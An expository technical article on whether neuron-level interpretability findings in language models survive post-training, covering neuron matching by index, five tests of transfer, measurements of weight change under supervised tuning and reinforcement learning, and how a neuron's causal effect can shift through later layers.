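# Do neuron-level findings survive post-training? Stable activity, drifting weights and changed causal effects

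## Neurons, post-training variants and what transfer means

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the hidden units of the feed-forward parts. GPT2-medium, a small model by present standards, has 98,304 of them.

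Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. A typical finding is that a small set of neurons predicts or produces some behaviour. Each finding comes from one set of weights, but developers usually produce several. They pre-train a base model on a very large body of text, then train it further into a chat model, a reasoning model, or a model for medicine or mathematics. A neuron-level finding transfers if it holds in another model in the same family. Whether it does depends a good deal on the original claim about the neurons and on how researchers check it.

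### What one neuron does

A transformer maintains a vector called the residual stream at each token position. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. The final vector determines the scores (logits) of the possible next tokens.

Most recent models use gated feed-forward layers. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe such a layer one neuron at a time. Neuron $j$ has three weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream: a gate vector $g_j$, an up-projection vector $u_j$ and a write vector $w_j$, which is column $j$ of the layer's down-projection matrix. With $x$ for the normalised residual stream, the neuron's activation is

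$$z_j = \sigma(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth function, often Swish, that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The layer then adds $\sum_j z_j w_j$ to the residual stream. So the two read weights, $g_j$ and $u_j$, determine when and how strongly the neuron is active, and the write vector determines what it adds.

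Suppose the gate product is 2 and the up-projection product is 3. Swish of 2 is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3 and the neuron adds 5.3 times $w_j$. On another token with the same gate product, the up-projection product might be −3, and the neuron would subtract 5.3 times $w_j$ instead. A gated neuron can therefore push in two opposite directions depending on context. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both $u_j$ and $w_j$ leaves the layer's output unchanged, although every activation of that neuron changes sign. An activation therefore means little without the write vector it multiplies, and the write vector means little without the later layers that read it. A neuron's effect on the output is roughly its activation times the downstream response to its write vector, and training can alter one of these without the other.

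### Why neurons are a unit of study again

For some years, most interpretability researchers considered single neurons a poor unit of analysis, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and many concepts are spread across several neurons. The popular alternative was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active units. Each unit corresponds to a direction in activation space, called a feature.

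Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, such as whether, and by how much, the base model Llama 3.1 8B prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". They looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units that accounts for this preference. Setting every unit outside a good circuit to its average value preserves the preference, while doing the same to the circuit's own units destroys it.

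Two changes to earlier practice brought neurons level with SAE features. The first was to use the activations $z_j$ instead of the feed-forward layer's output, where the down-projection has already mixed the neurons together. This shrank the circuits about a hundredfold. The second was a better method of estimating each unit's importance, which closed the rest of the gap. About 200 neurons then gave near-perfect scores on both criteria. Arora and colleagues suspect that the activations work better because the nonlinearity acts on each $z_j$ separately, which makes them more natural units of analysis than the coordinates of the mixed output.

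Agreement in templated sentences is an easy task, and according to the paper, a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The result still matters for transfer because every variant of the model comes with neurons at the same layers and indices, whereas an SAE has to be trained and reconstructs the model's activations only approximately. The paper's agreement circuits come from the base model, but its other main experiment, on state capitals, uses the Instruct variant. In that experiment, scaling a single neuron (number 8,079 in layer 23) changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. Anyone who combines the two results into one account of "Llama's neurons" has already assumed, perhaps without noticing, that findings carry over between variants.

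### What post-training does to the weights

Post-training comes in four main kinds. In supervised tuning, developers continue next-token training on examples of the answers they want. In preference optimisation, they use pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a learned judge or an automatic checker scores them, and training shifts the weights towards the answers that scored well. Domain adaptation is more like extra pre-training on text from one field, and it can be extensive. Llemma, a mathematics model, was trained on 750 billion tokens starting from Llama 2, which is 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget according to Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) in *Independence Tests for Language Models*.

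For a neuron these all amount to the same operation. Training starts from the base model's weights and changes them in many small steps. It does not normally add, remove or reorder neurons, so neuron 8,079 of layer 23 in the base model has an obvious successor in the chat model, at the same address. (Pruning is an exception. Developers made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and after such a cut the addresses no longer line up by themselves.)

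### Matching neurons by index

A neuron's index has no shared meaning across models trained from different random initializations. If the neurons in a feed-forward layer are shuffled and each keeps its three weight vectors, the sum $\sum_j z_j w_j$ has the same terms in a different order, so the layer computes the same function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) lists this permutation symmetry among several in transformer weights. Which neuron ends up as number 8,079 is therefore an accident of the random initialization.

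Separately trained models mostly do not learn the same neurons in a different order. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, over 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5% of neurons had a clear counterpart in the other models, even though the shared architecture and training data made matches more likely. Studies that compare unrelated models therefore have to search for matching neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), for instance, pairs two neurons only if each is the other's nearest neighbour on a similarity measure.

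The contrast with post-training comes from when the randomness acts. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a small image classifier at the start of training, changed as little as one weight in the copy, and trained both on identical data in identical order. The two ended up in different low-loss regions of weight space, and reordering the neurons did not place them in the same region. Pre-trained networks stayed in the same region under perturbations orders of magnitude larger. However, fine-tuning runs of the same language model can still settle in different regions, and in some tests longer pre-training made this worse. Separate regions need not mean that neurons have swapped places. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), the best alignment of the units inside attention heads across such fine-tuning runs left every unit in its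 original position.

Zhu and colleagues give the broadest evidence on feed-forward neurons. They took 21 models of the Llama 2 architecture, matched the hidden units of each pair of models by similarity while ignoring their positions, and tested whether the matching paired units with the same index more often than chance. It did for all 69 pairs of related models, including those with Llemma. The test covers thousands of neurons at once, so a small share of displaced ones would not change the result.

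Evidence from single neurons is more mixed. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) identifies the vocabulary token most strongly associated with each neuron's up-projection weights, and finds that this token is the same in Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version in 75.4% of cases. *NEX* (2026) reports transplanting selected neurons, with all three weight vectors, from the Thinking variant of Qwen3-VL-8B into the matching Instruct variant. Neurons that the method had rated useful for reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 7.77 percentage points, while those it had rated redundant lowered it by 0.13 points. In the 32B model, the gain was 1.99 points. The transplants probably would not have helped if the addresses in the two variants were unrelated. By contrast, *Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport* (2020) compared units before and after standard fine-tuning and concluded that they may trade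 roles, possibly in large numbers.

Matching neurons by index is a sound default between variants of one base model, but it establishes only which two neurons to compare, not whether they still serve the same function.

### Detecting, causing, being the place

A neuron's activity can predict a model's behavior without causing it, in which case the behavior continues when the neuron is removed. Even if removing a neuron stops the behavior, removing a different neuron may stop it too, so the result doesn't show that the behavior is located in either one.

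Claims about neurons come in the same three strengths. A detection claim says that a neuron's activation predicts a behaviour. A causal claim says that changing the activation changes the behaviour. A localisation claim adds that the behaviour depends on this neuron and not on others. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), distinguishes the first two: methods that search a corpus or train a classifier find neurons that encode a concept, but do not show that the model's predictions depend on them.

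Researchers usually detect information in neurons with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations, such as whether an answer is false. They rank neurons by the probe's weights, but the ranking depends on how they train the probe. An L1 penalty drives most weights to zero and leaves a few specialised neurons, while an L2 penalty spreads the weight over groups of neurons that vary together. So a short list from an L1 probe does not show that only those neurons hold the information. Sajjad and colleagues add that a probe can memorise its task, so careful studies also run control tasks.

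Researchers often compare a probe's performance across variants using AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe gives false answers a raw score of 0.8 and true ones 0.4 in the chat model, and flags answers scoring above 0.6. If every activation is half as large in the base model, the scores become 0.4 and 0.2, so the probe flags nothing and its accuracy on a balanced set falls to 50%. AUROC is still 1 because false answers still score higher than true ones. AUROC is therefore a fair measure of whether the information survives, but a probe with a high AUROC may fail as a detector if its old threshold is kept.

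Causal claims need an intervention. Ablation replaces an activation with zero or its average, scaling multiplies it by a factor, and patching overwrites it with its value from another run. The choice of intervention can change the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Patching in their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. These neurons were nearly constant, with values typically around 2.5 in size that varied by about 0.1 between questions. Zeroing them removed a steady signal that the answer depends on, and there was no sign that they held information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

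The same paper shows that neurons can have a causal effect on a behaviour without the behaviour being localised in them. Yavuz asked three small models two-step questions, such as the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower, and patched in the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the models then scored the intermediate answer (here, France) higher than the final one (Paris); patching random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the effect. This count uses the models' scores, not text they generated, and covers only alternatives within the chosen 12, so there could well be more outside.

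### Five tests of transfer

"The neuron transfers" can mean at least five things, because researchers check it in five ways.

1. A frozen probe still predicts. One trains a probe on one variant, fixes its weights, and feeds it activations from another, as Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, did with neurons associated with hallucination. A good AUROC supports the detection claim in the second model, for the probe's neurons taken together. A few strong ones can hold up the score while the rest drift.

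2. Activations correlate. One runs both variants on the same text and correlates neuron $j$ with its successor. *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units* (2021) did this for every unit of a network before and after fine-tuning. A high correlation means that the neuron still responds to the same inputs. But correlation ignores scale, so a neuron at half its old strength can score 1, and the write vector does not enter the calculation at all.

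3. The weights have barely moved. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between the weights at the same layer and position, which *Let's Focus on Neuron* (2024) used to find the neurons that fine-tuning had changed most. Near-identical weights mean that the neuron computes the same function of its input. The input itself comes from earlier layers, which training has changed too.

4. A fresh search finds the same neurons. Here one repeats the whole discovery procedure on the second variant and compares the lists. In the LLaMA-7B series, *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) reports a Jaccard similarity (shared members divided by all members) of 0.56 to 0.62 before and after fine-tuning, over six types of instruction. For lists of equal length, 0.6 means that three quarters of each list reappears. How much of the missing quarter to blame on fine-tuning is unclear without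 a noise ceiling, the overlap one gets by repeating the search on the same model. A neuron can also drop off the list without changing at all, because others overtook it.

5. The same intervention has the same effect. This is the only one of the five that bears directly on a causal claim. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, found neurons in similar late layers that separate harmful from harmless requests in both base and instruction-tuned models, yet switching them off substantially reduced refusals only in the tuned ones.

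Even a matching effect needs the right control. Zeroing Yavuz's 12 capital-city neurons on ten new questions still cut the margin by 24%, but that drop alone does not show successful transfer, because the neurons seemed to carry nothing specific to any question. Comparing them with random neurons did not reveal this, but replacing their values with those from other inputs did.

A neuron could pass the other four tests and still fail on intervention. It could keep the same read weights and write vector, respond to the same harmful requests, and top the list in both variants, while training changes how later layers use the direction it writes. If those layers make little use of that direction in the base model but produce a refusal from it after training, the neuron's causal effect goes from negligible to large even though the neuron itself is unchanged. Conversely, an intervention can work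 in both variants on a neuron that a fresh search misses, if the search ranks neurons by activation differences and the neuron's strength lies in its write vector. A matching effect is not enough to settle localisation in either direction, because one would also have to search each variant for other neurons that do the same job.

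## How far post-training moves the weights

Post-training can change a model's behaviour a great deal while hardly moving its weights. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised tuning on two Qwen2.5 models, using the same amount of data and number of steps for both methods. Reinforcement learning moved the weights by a little under 0.3% of their size on average in both models. Supervised tuning moved them by 0.7% in the 32B model and 1.9% in Math-7B. These figures are twice the ratios printed in the paper, which divides by the weights before and after training added together. Whether such small changes matter for a given neuron depends on their location and direction, which these averages don't show.

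### Ways to measure the change

The relative norm of an update is $\|\Delta W\|_F / \|W\|_F$, where $W$ is a weight matrix before training, $\Delta W$ is what training adds to it, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It measures the update's overall size but not how the change is distributed across the weights. A relative norm of 1% could mean that every weight changed by 1%, or that one weight of typical size in every 10,000 doubled and the rest did not change.

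Cosine similarity compares the direction of a neuron's weight vector before and after training. It ignores length, so a neuron whose weights all double still scores 1. Small changes in direction also barely lower it. If training adds a component perpendicular to the old vector and 1% as long, the similarity is $1/\sqrt{1+0.01^2}$, or 0.99995, and at 10% it is still 0.995. Some researchers therefore rank neurons by drift, as Gao and colleagues do for their hallucination-associated neurons, but a ranking does not show how far even the most changed neuron moved.

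The ordering can still help identify useful neurons. *Let's Focus on Neuron* describes fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat for translation, selecting the neurons with the lowest similarity, then restarting the fine-tuning and updating only those neurons. On 20,000 English–Chinese examples, updating 9% of the parameters gave a translation score (BLEU) of 28.7, compared with 22.2 for updating all of them. The neurons that moved most were therefore enough to learn the task, though the others may also have contributed in the first run.

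The share of weights changed ignores the size of each change, and it depends heavily on what one counts as a change.

The rank of $\Delta W$ is the number of independent directions in it. A rank-1 update to a down-projection can alter the layer's output along only one direction of the residual stream, while a full-rank update can alter it along all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports ranks of 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum in four models, and *RL's Razor* (2025) reports full rank for every training method it compares. But these results are weak evidence about the shape of an update, because rank counts a direction even if the update barely changes the output along it, and random noise also has full rank.

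### Supervised tuning, preferences and rewards

Mukherjee and colleagues compared public checkpoints from before and after each training stage, and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Supervised tuning left only 6 to 15% of weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which in their usage includes preference methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), left 68.5 to 96.0% unchanged. They then repeated two of the runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time and freezing the rest. The resulting models were nearly the same as those from the original runs. For DPO, 94.0% of weights matched, and for PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method, 90.5% did. In both cases, all weights matched to within 0.0001.

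Changing a small share of the weights can still affect most neurons. The changes were spread about evenly across layers and matrices, except for the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has three vectors of 4,096 weights. In the Tulu 3 version of that model, DPO changed 18.6% of the weights, or about 2,300 per neuron on average. Unless the changes cluster very strongly by neuron, few neurons can have been left entirely unchanged.

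How far post-training moves a model also depends more on where the training text comes from than on which method is used. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised tuning on a model's own filtered answers left about 90% of weights unchanged, whereas DPO on text unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged. *RL's Razor* reaches a similar conclusion using KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the base model. At equal task performance, methods that trained on the model's own samples moved the probabilities less, even when they used only correct answers and never penalised wrong ones. SimPO, a preference method, behaved like supervised tuning when its examples came from outside the model.

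*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives further exceptions. Two supervised variants of the same 1.5B reasoning model kept 12% and 60% of their weights unchanged. The paper also lists a case of long domain training, from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in which only 2.3% of weights stayed the same. It classes this case as supervised tuning, and by this measure it looks like many ordinary supervised runs. But once nearly every weight has changed, the share of unchanged weights can barely fall any lower, so it can't show how much further the long mathematics run moved them.

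For Qwen2.5-0.5B, *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports an update norm of 10.4 for supervised tuning and 1.37 for the DPO stage that followed, about an eighth as much. The DPO run also had fewer steps (570 against 1,840), so the different objective doesn't account for all of the difference.

### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues thought that training had left most of the unchanged weights untouched, and in the PRIME run they put the share that it never updated at 72%. Later work attributed much of this to the number format. Most models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, in which larger values are spaced further apart.

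Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, followed individual training steps in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. About 99% of the parameters received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights were the same afterwards. A weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size to change its rounded value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical step at their learning rate is about 0.000003, so the change would take about 26 steps in the same direction. Training software normally keeps a 32-bit master copy in which these small steps add up, so a weight may have moved there even if its bfloat16 value is the same. In their runs, much higher learning rates made reinforcement learning unstable, which limits the method to rates at which most single-step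 changes are too small to alter the bfloat16 weights.

*RL's Razor* reports that the same training in 32-bit precision, which avoids the rounding, gave equally good models with no sparsity. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that 32-bit master weights can change at every coordinate, whereas training directly in bfloat16 loses small increments and needs a higher learning rate to compensate.

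The counting rule also affects how many weights appear unchanged. Under a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, a weight of 0.0001 can change by 5% and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the tolerance with a test equivalent to checking whether the stored bits are the same. (They are not the Zhu and colleagues who matched neurons across Llama 2 models.) By this test, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised tuning left 0.6 to 18.8% unchanged. For the DeepCoder-1.5B checkpoint, they got 45.5%, while Wu and colleagues got 70.3% using the fixed tolerance.

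| Training | Model before and after | Weights unchanged | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | Qwen3-8B-Base to Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | 0.6% | Zhu and colleagues, same bits |
| Supervised tuning | Qwen3-14B-Base to UniReason-14B-think-SFT | 18.8% | Zhu and colleagues, same bits |
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B, SFT to DPO | 81.4% | Mukherjee and colleagues, fixed tolerance |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B, SFT to DPO | 95.2% | Mukherjee and colleagues, fixed tolerance |
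| Reinforcement learning | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT to Klear-Reasoner-8B | 69.5% | Zhu and colleagues, same bits |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 base to DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% | Mukherjee and colleagues, fixed tolerance |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed tasks | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to NV-ProRL | 38.4% | Zhu and colleagues, same bits |
| Long mathematics training | Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.3% | Wu and colleagues, fixed tolerance |

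One exception is *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), which reports that roughly 98% of parameters changed in every Qwen3-14B variant it examines, including the one trained by reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues found 68.3% unchanged in a reinforcement-learning variant of Qwen3-14B-Base. A different number format or tolerance could produce a gap that large.

Still, rounding affects the model's computation as well as the measured change in weights. A model running in bfloat16 computes with the old value of any weight that rounds back to it.

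### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues argue that sparsity is a side effect of a more stable pattern, in which training from a given model tends to change weights in the same places. They compared the positions of the changed weights across five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same 1.5B model but used different data and algorithms. In the down-projection of one middle layer, the Jaccard similarity was 0.585, compared with the 0.453 expected if the positions were independent. This overlap is clearly above chance, but the runs still differed in many of the weights they changed.

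Two reinforcement-learning runs can change many of the same weights in unrelated directions. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of runs layer by layer and found that their updates were nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarity close to zero. Long random vectors are also nearly orthogonal, so this shows that the updates share no common direction, not that they oppose each other. Averaging the weights of two such models worsened performance on school mathematics, whereas averaging two supervised models improved it.

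The pre-trained weights themselves seem to determine which places are favoured. Any weight matrix has principal directions, along which it stretches its input most. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes the weights most important to these directions less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often. Rounding again partly explains the second tendency, since a small weight needs only a small change to reach its next stored value. Zhu and colleagues then rewrote two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base in rotated coordinates, which scrambled the arrangement of the weights without changing the model's function. The overlap between the weights changed in this model and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance level in the two rotated layers but stayed high in the others.

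The principal directions hardly turn under reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-8B, the angles between the directions before and after training were small, and the singular values (the amounts by which $W$ stretches each direction) were nearly identical. Supervised tuning produced much larger rotations. The same contrast appeared in two Qwen3-14B variants with similar mathematics scores, so it doesn't just reflect one model having learned more. The size of the update limits how far the directions can turn. If $\gamma_k$ is the gap between the $k$-th and the next singular value of $W$, the sine of the angle through which the top $k$ directions turn is at most $\|\Delta W\|_2/\gamma_k$, where $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the update. A small update therefore guarantees stable directions only where the gap is wide.

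*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) had earlier described instruction tuning as rotating the knowledge in feed-forward layers towards the tasks that users set. The later measurements are consistent with this for supervised tuning, but they track geometric directions, not what those directions mean. They also suggest that rotation is not a general feature of post-training, because the DPO and SimPO variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Zhu and colleagues examined rotated as little as the reinforcement-learning models. Neurons within a rotated layer may also have rotated by different amounts, since a principal direction combines the weights of thousands of neurons.

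### Activations before and after

The direct evidence on single units is older and comes from a small network. *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units* examines a recurrent language tagger pre-trained on news and fine-tuned on social media. Most units' activations stayed highly correlated with their activations before fine-tuning, though the paper shows this as a heat map and gives no number. One unit responded to proper nouns such as "George" and "Washington" before fine-tuning, and to any capitalised word, such as "Man" or "Father", during fine-tuning. It may have been detecting capital letters all along. In news, a capital in mid-sentence nearly always marks a name, so a name detector and a capital-letter detector would have almost the same activations on news text, and a correlation could hardly distinguish them.

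Most newer comparisons of language models look at features or whole layers. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that learn one set of features for two models, with a separate vector for each feature in each model. Under both supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, most features had vectors of about equal length in the base and tuned models, and strongly model-specific features were rare. This suggests that the two models share most of what they represent. Tools built for one model may still not work on the other, as when SAEs failed to transfer between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B. Later layers may also use a feature differently in the two models even if its vectors are equally long.

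Differences tend to appear in later layers. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) reports that supervised tuning barely changed the dimensionality of representations in the lower half of the network, but raised it sharply from about 60% of the way up. Weight change around that depth also best predicted how much a model's accuracy improved.

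*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares training methods with each other, not with the base model. It uses CKA, a similarity score for whole layers that is 1 when two sets of representations match up to rotation and scale. The score between supervised tuning and a close variant of it stayed above 0.99 throughout. In comparisons involving DPO, the score dropped in the final third of the layers, to about 0.45 in Qwen3-4B and 0.62 in Llama-3.2-3B. Small differences may have accumulated through the layers, but the DPO updates themselves also diverged more in the deeper layers, which may account for some of the drop.

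### Why small changes can add up

Two updates with the same norm can shift a neuron's gate product by very different amounts, even if they change the same number of weights. For example, training might move each of the 4,096 weights in a gate vector by 0.0001, while every entry of the input has size 1. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel and the gate product typically shifts by about 64 × 0.0001, or 0.006. If each change has the same sign as the input entry it multiplies, nothing cancels and the shift is 0.41.

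Training produces updates closer to the second kind. The gradient for a gate vector on one token is that token's input multiplied by a single number, so the accumulated update is largely a weighted sum of the neuron's training inputs. Unlike random noise of the same size, this update has the most effect on inputs similar to those and may have almost none on others.

Shifts also add up across layers, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If 32 layers each shift the stream by one unit in unrelated directions, the total shift is about 5.7 units, compared with 32 if they all shift it in the same direction. Later layers also take the shifted stream as input, which can enlarge or damp the shift.

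Weights also differ in how much the output depends on them. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) measures this with the Fisher value $F_i$ of weight $i$, the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the model's own answers with respect to that weight. The paper proves that the expected gradient obeys $|g_i| \le c\sqrt{F_i}$, where $c$ depends on the training signal but not on the weight, so the expected gradient is small for weights that barely affect the output. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the top 1% of weights by Fisher value included 47% of the top 1% by gradient. Training only the top 0.1% by Fisher value gave 85% of full training's improvement in mathematics, while random sets of the same size did much worse. This experiment compares choices of which weights to train, though, and does not test a trained update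 against noise.

A control in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* comes closer to that. The paper compares two normal DPO runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B with a third in which the preferred and rejected answers were swapped in a random half of the pairs, so the labels held no consistent preference. The update norm was 1.37 in all three runs. Stable rank, a version of rank that discounts weak directions, was 0.053 and 0.054 in the normal runs and 0.055 in the swapped one. On about 190 held-out pairs, the normal models favoured the preferred answer 65% and 74% of the time, and the swapped one 51%, no better than guessing.

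## How a neuron's effect can change while its activity does not

The size of a weight change is also a poor predictor of a single neuron's effect on the output, because that effect is the product of the neuron's activation and other factors.

### The effect formula

Let $m$ be some output quantity, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Let $\nabla m$ be its gradient with respect to the residual stream just after neuron $j$'s layer. This is a vector as long as the stream. Each entry is the rate at which $m$ rises when that entry of the stream rises, with all later layers responding as they normally would. Neuron $j$ adds $z_j w_j$ to the stream. Setting its activation to zero takes that vector away, so to first order $m$ falls by

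$$E_j(x) = z_j(x)\,\bigl(\nabla m(x)\cdot w_j\bigr)$$

If the activation is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, ablation lowers $m$ by 2 logits. Replacing the activation with another value $c$, as mean ablation and patching do, lowers $m$ by $(z_j - c)(\nabla m\cdot w_j)$.

Yavuz used this estimate to shortlist neurons before intervening on them. He multiplied each activation by the derivative of the margin with respect to that activation. By the chain rule, this derivative is $\nabla m\cdot w_j$.

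Correlating a neuron's activations across two variants compares only $z_j$. Even if the activations are identical, the neuron's effects in the two variants can differ in size or even in sign.

### What correlation and AUROC leave out

Because correlation ignores scale, fine-tuning could halve the effect in the example, from 2 logits to 1, without lowering the correlation at all.

Correlation also ignores a constant added to every activation, and such a shift can matter more. Yavuz's 12 capital-city neurons mattered because of a steady signal that hardly varied between questions. If training moved their activations to around zero but kept the small variation, the correlation would still be 1, but zeroing the neurons would now remove almost nothing. Patching in values from other questions would do as little as before, because a patch replaces only the variation, so whether the effect survived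 would depend on which intervention was used to measure it.

AUROC is even less sensitive than correlation, because any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged. Suppose a neuron's activations on three answers go from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 30. The correlation between the old and new activations is 0.88, and the AUROC stays the same. If nothing else has changed, the neuron's effect on the third answer is ten times as large.

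This invariance holds when training rescales one neuron or a probe's total score, but not when it rescales the neurons inside a probe by different amounts. If a probe adds two activations, an answer with activations 3 and 0 scores above one with 0 and 2, but halving the first neuron's activations reverses the order. So a stable AUROC for a frozen probe rules out some changes in the activations, but none in the write vectors or the later layers.

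### How much a small rotation can do

When $\nabla m$ and $w_j$ are scaled to length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. A dot product of 0.05 is about three times the typical size for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions (about 1/64, or 0.016), even though the angle is 87.1 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular.

Now suppose training turns the write vector, and the cosine between the old and new vectors is $\rho$. The new dot product with the gradient can lie anywhere in the range

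$$0.05\,\rho \pm \sqrt{(1-0.05^2)(1-\rho^2)}$$

A cosine of 0.99 means the vector has turned by 8.1 degrees. If it turned directly towards the gradient, the dot product is now 0.19, nearly four times the old value. If it turned directly away from it, the dot product is now −0.09, and the neuron pushes the output in the opposite direction from before.

| Cosine between old and new write vector | Angle turned | Lowest dot product | Highest dot product | Typical shift if the turn is random |
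|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.1° | −0.09 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.0007 |
| 0.9999 | 0.8° | 0.036 | 0.064 | 0.0002 |

A random turn has almost no effect, because only about 1/64 of the movement lies along the gradient. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) replaces part of a fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's and measures the change in loss. It similarly rejects random directions as a baseline because later layers may barely respond to them, and uses randomly sampled activation differences instead.

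Training turns a write vector in a direction set by the loss, not at random. On a single token, the gradient for a write vector is the neuron's activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream. If the loss on that token depends on $m$ alone, the update points exactly along $\nabla m$ or against it. Over many tokens these directions vary and partly cancel, so real updates fall between a random direction and exact alignment with or against $\nabla m$. The change in the neuron's effect therefore depends more on the direction of drift than on its size, and the cosine between the old and new write vectors measures only the size.

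The average changes reported in the last section limit how much the dot product can change. If reinforcement learning moves a write vector by 0.3% of its length, the dot product can change by at most 0.003, from 0.05 to between 0.047 and 0.053. With the 1.9% measured for supervised tuning of Math-7B, it could end up between 0.031 and 0.069. Individual neurons may have moved much further than the average, but a typical neuron's write vector turns too little to remove an effect of this size. If the effect does vanish, the cause is probably a change outside that neuron's write vector.

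### When later layers respond differently

The change in a neuron's effect most likely arises in the later layers, since they contain so many weights. A neuron's output reaches $m$ partly through a direct path to the logits and partly through later neurons and attention heads.

In the first example, the dot product of 0.5 might consist of 0.1 from the direct path and 0.4 from a path through one later neuron. Each unit of neuron $j$'s activation raises the later neuron's activation by 0.2, and each unit of the later neuron's activation raises $m$ by 2. Suppose training changes the later neuron's read weights so that neuron $j$'s effect on it goes from 0.2 to −0.05 per unit. That path now contributes −0.1 and the total is zero. Ablating neuron $j$ therefore no longer changes $m$ to first order, although neuron $j$'s activations and three weight vectors are the same as before.

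No single later neuron has to change much. If 1,000 of them each contribute 0.0005 less, the dot product also falls from 0.5 to zero. A later neuron can even stop responding with its own weights unchanged, if other signals in the tuned model close its gate on those prompts.

Even within one model, components differ widely in how much their outputs affect the model's output. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) patched three components at the same depth and measured how far each patch shifted a readout of the model's internal state and the margin between two answers. The readout shifted by similar amounts for all three, between 1.63 and 1.83, but the margin shifted by 2.56 for one component and only 0.44 and 0.35 for the other two. Across individual trials, the two shifts correlated weakly, at 0.08 to 0.27.

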